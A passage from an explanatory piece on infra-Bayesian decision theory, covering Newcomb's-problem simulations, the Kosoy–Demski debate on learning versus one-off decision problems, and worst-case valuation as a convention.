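Aryal and colleagues also tested Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the closed box. The predictor reads the agent's policy, which is a probability of taking only the closed box, and is right with probability a. Taking only the closed box is worth 10a dollars on average, and taking both is worth 11 − 10a, so taking only the closed box is better if a is above 0.55. If a is 0.6, it is worth $6 and taking both is worth $5. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the better policy on each side of this threshold.

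The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn and made the choice a UDT 1.1 agent would make. The test shows that the program handles a simple policy-dependent environment correctly, but it doesn't show that an agent could learn how such an environment works.

These problems are also stateless, meaning the agent observes nothing relevant before it acts. Its policy is a single probability, with no separate policy-points for situations it might never reach. Counterfactual mugging and Transparent Newcomb need at least two policy-points, and a trap needs a state the agent cannot leave. The experiments therefore support the claim that one can compute infra-Bayesian choices in small cases. They provide little evidence about learning the value of unchosen policies in general, because they tested learning and predictors only separately.

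### Whether decision problems should be learning problems

Kosoy thinks we should pose decision problems as learning problems from the start. Describing a single encounter with a predictor doesn't explain how the agent learned the rules. In an exchange with Demski, Kosoy argued that without a sequence of experiences to learn from, such problems may be poor starting points or may not make sense at all. In Kosoy's view, we should first specify what a good agent would achieve, for instance with a bound on its regret, and then look for algorithms that achieve it. To study one-off games between agents that can read each other's source code, Kosoy would repeatedly pair members of a population of learning agents so that they could learn to reason about source code.

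Demski agreed that repetition resolves many of these problems, but did not want an agent to need repeated encounters with each one. Someone who has learned the rules of chess can improve by working through games in their head. In the same way, an agent can learn from calculations about similar or simpler cases before it first faces a new one. Demski describes these cases as earlier in "logical time", and thinks that in this sense every game is a repeated game. Kosoy replied that the agent still needs experience to learn the rules of chess. Demski accepted this, but said that an agent could have enough experience to learn the rules without having enough to learn to play well.

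Demski also pointed out that literal repetition can give the wrong result if the agent cares much less about the future than the present. Suppose a predictor fills the closed box only if the agent took just that box last time. Taking both boxes gains $1,000 now and loses $1 million at the next encounter. If the next encounter is so far away that a dollar then is worth less than a tenth of a cent to the agent now, the agent will take both boxes every time, though it might wish it could commit to taking one.

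Kosoy has proposed a way for a learning agent to learn from calculations, which makes the two positions closer than they first appear. The agent can run programs on a computer, and in some of its hypotheses, part of the world behaves like a certain program. Suppose experience supports a hypothesis that uses a short but very slow program. In its free time, the agent could discover that a longer, faster program gives the same results, and then use that program to act well in new situations. Kosoy thinks this captures what is useful in Demski's idea without requiring the agent to prove theorems.

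An agent could replace some trials with calculation. If it knew how a predictor worked, it could simulate the predictor's response to a policy of paying without adopting that policy. But it would first need evidence that the program it simulated described the real predictor. An agent that had no idea what taking 10 yields could not find out by calculating more.

### Worst cases as a convention

One can object that infra-Bayesianism replaces unsupported beliefs about untaken actions with a convention. A Bayesian agent that has never tried an action needs a prior to value it, and the prior may be arbitrary. An infra-Bayesian agent uses the lowest value its hypotheses allow, but it has no evidence that this value is correct.

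The choice of convention can change which arm an agent picks. Suppose arm 1 pays out with a probability between 0.35 and 0.9, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.5. An agent that judges by the worst case chooses arm 2, while one that judges by the best case, or by the midpoint of each range, chooses arm 1. If the probabilities can change at every step, an agent cannot learn from past results which convention will do better next time.

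The main reply is that the worst-case value is a guarantee, not a prediction. A value of 0 for taking 10 means only that the agent's hypotheses don't guarantee more than 0, which can be correct even if taking 10 would yield 1. A Bayesian agent with a mistaken prior has no such guarantee.

This reply justifies using the minimum for an agent that wants guarantees, but the guarantees depend on which hypotheses the agent considers and how much probability it gives them. Defenders of the theory describe the prior over hypotheses as a way of weighting regret, so that the agent may take longer to learn complex properties of the world than simple ones. In the repeated five-and-ten problem, whether the agent ever takes 10 depends on that prior.
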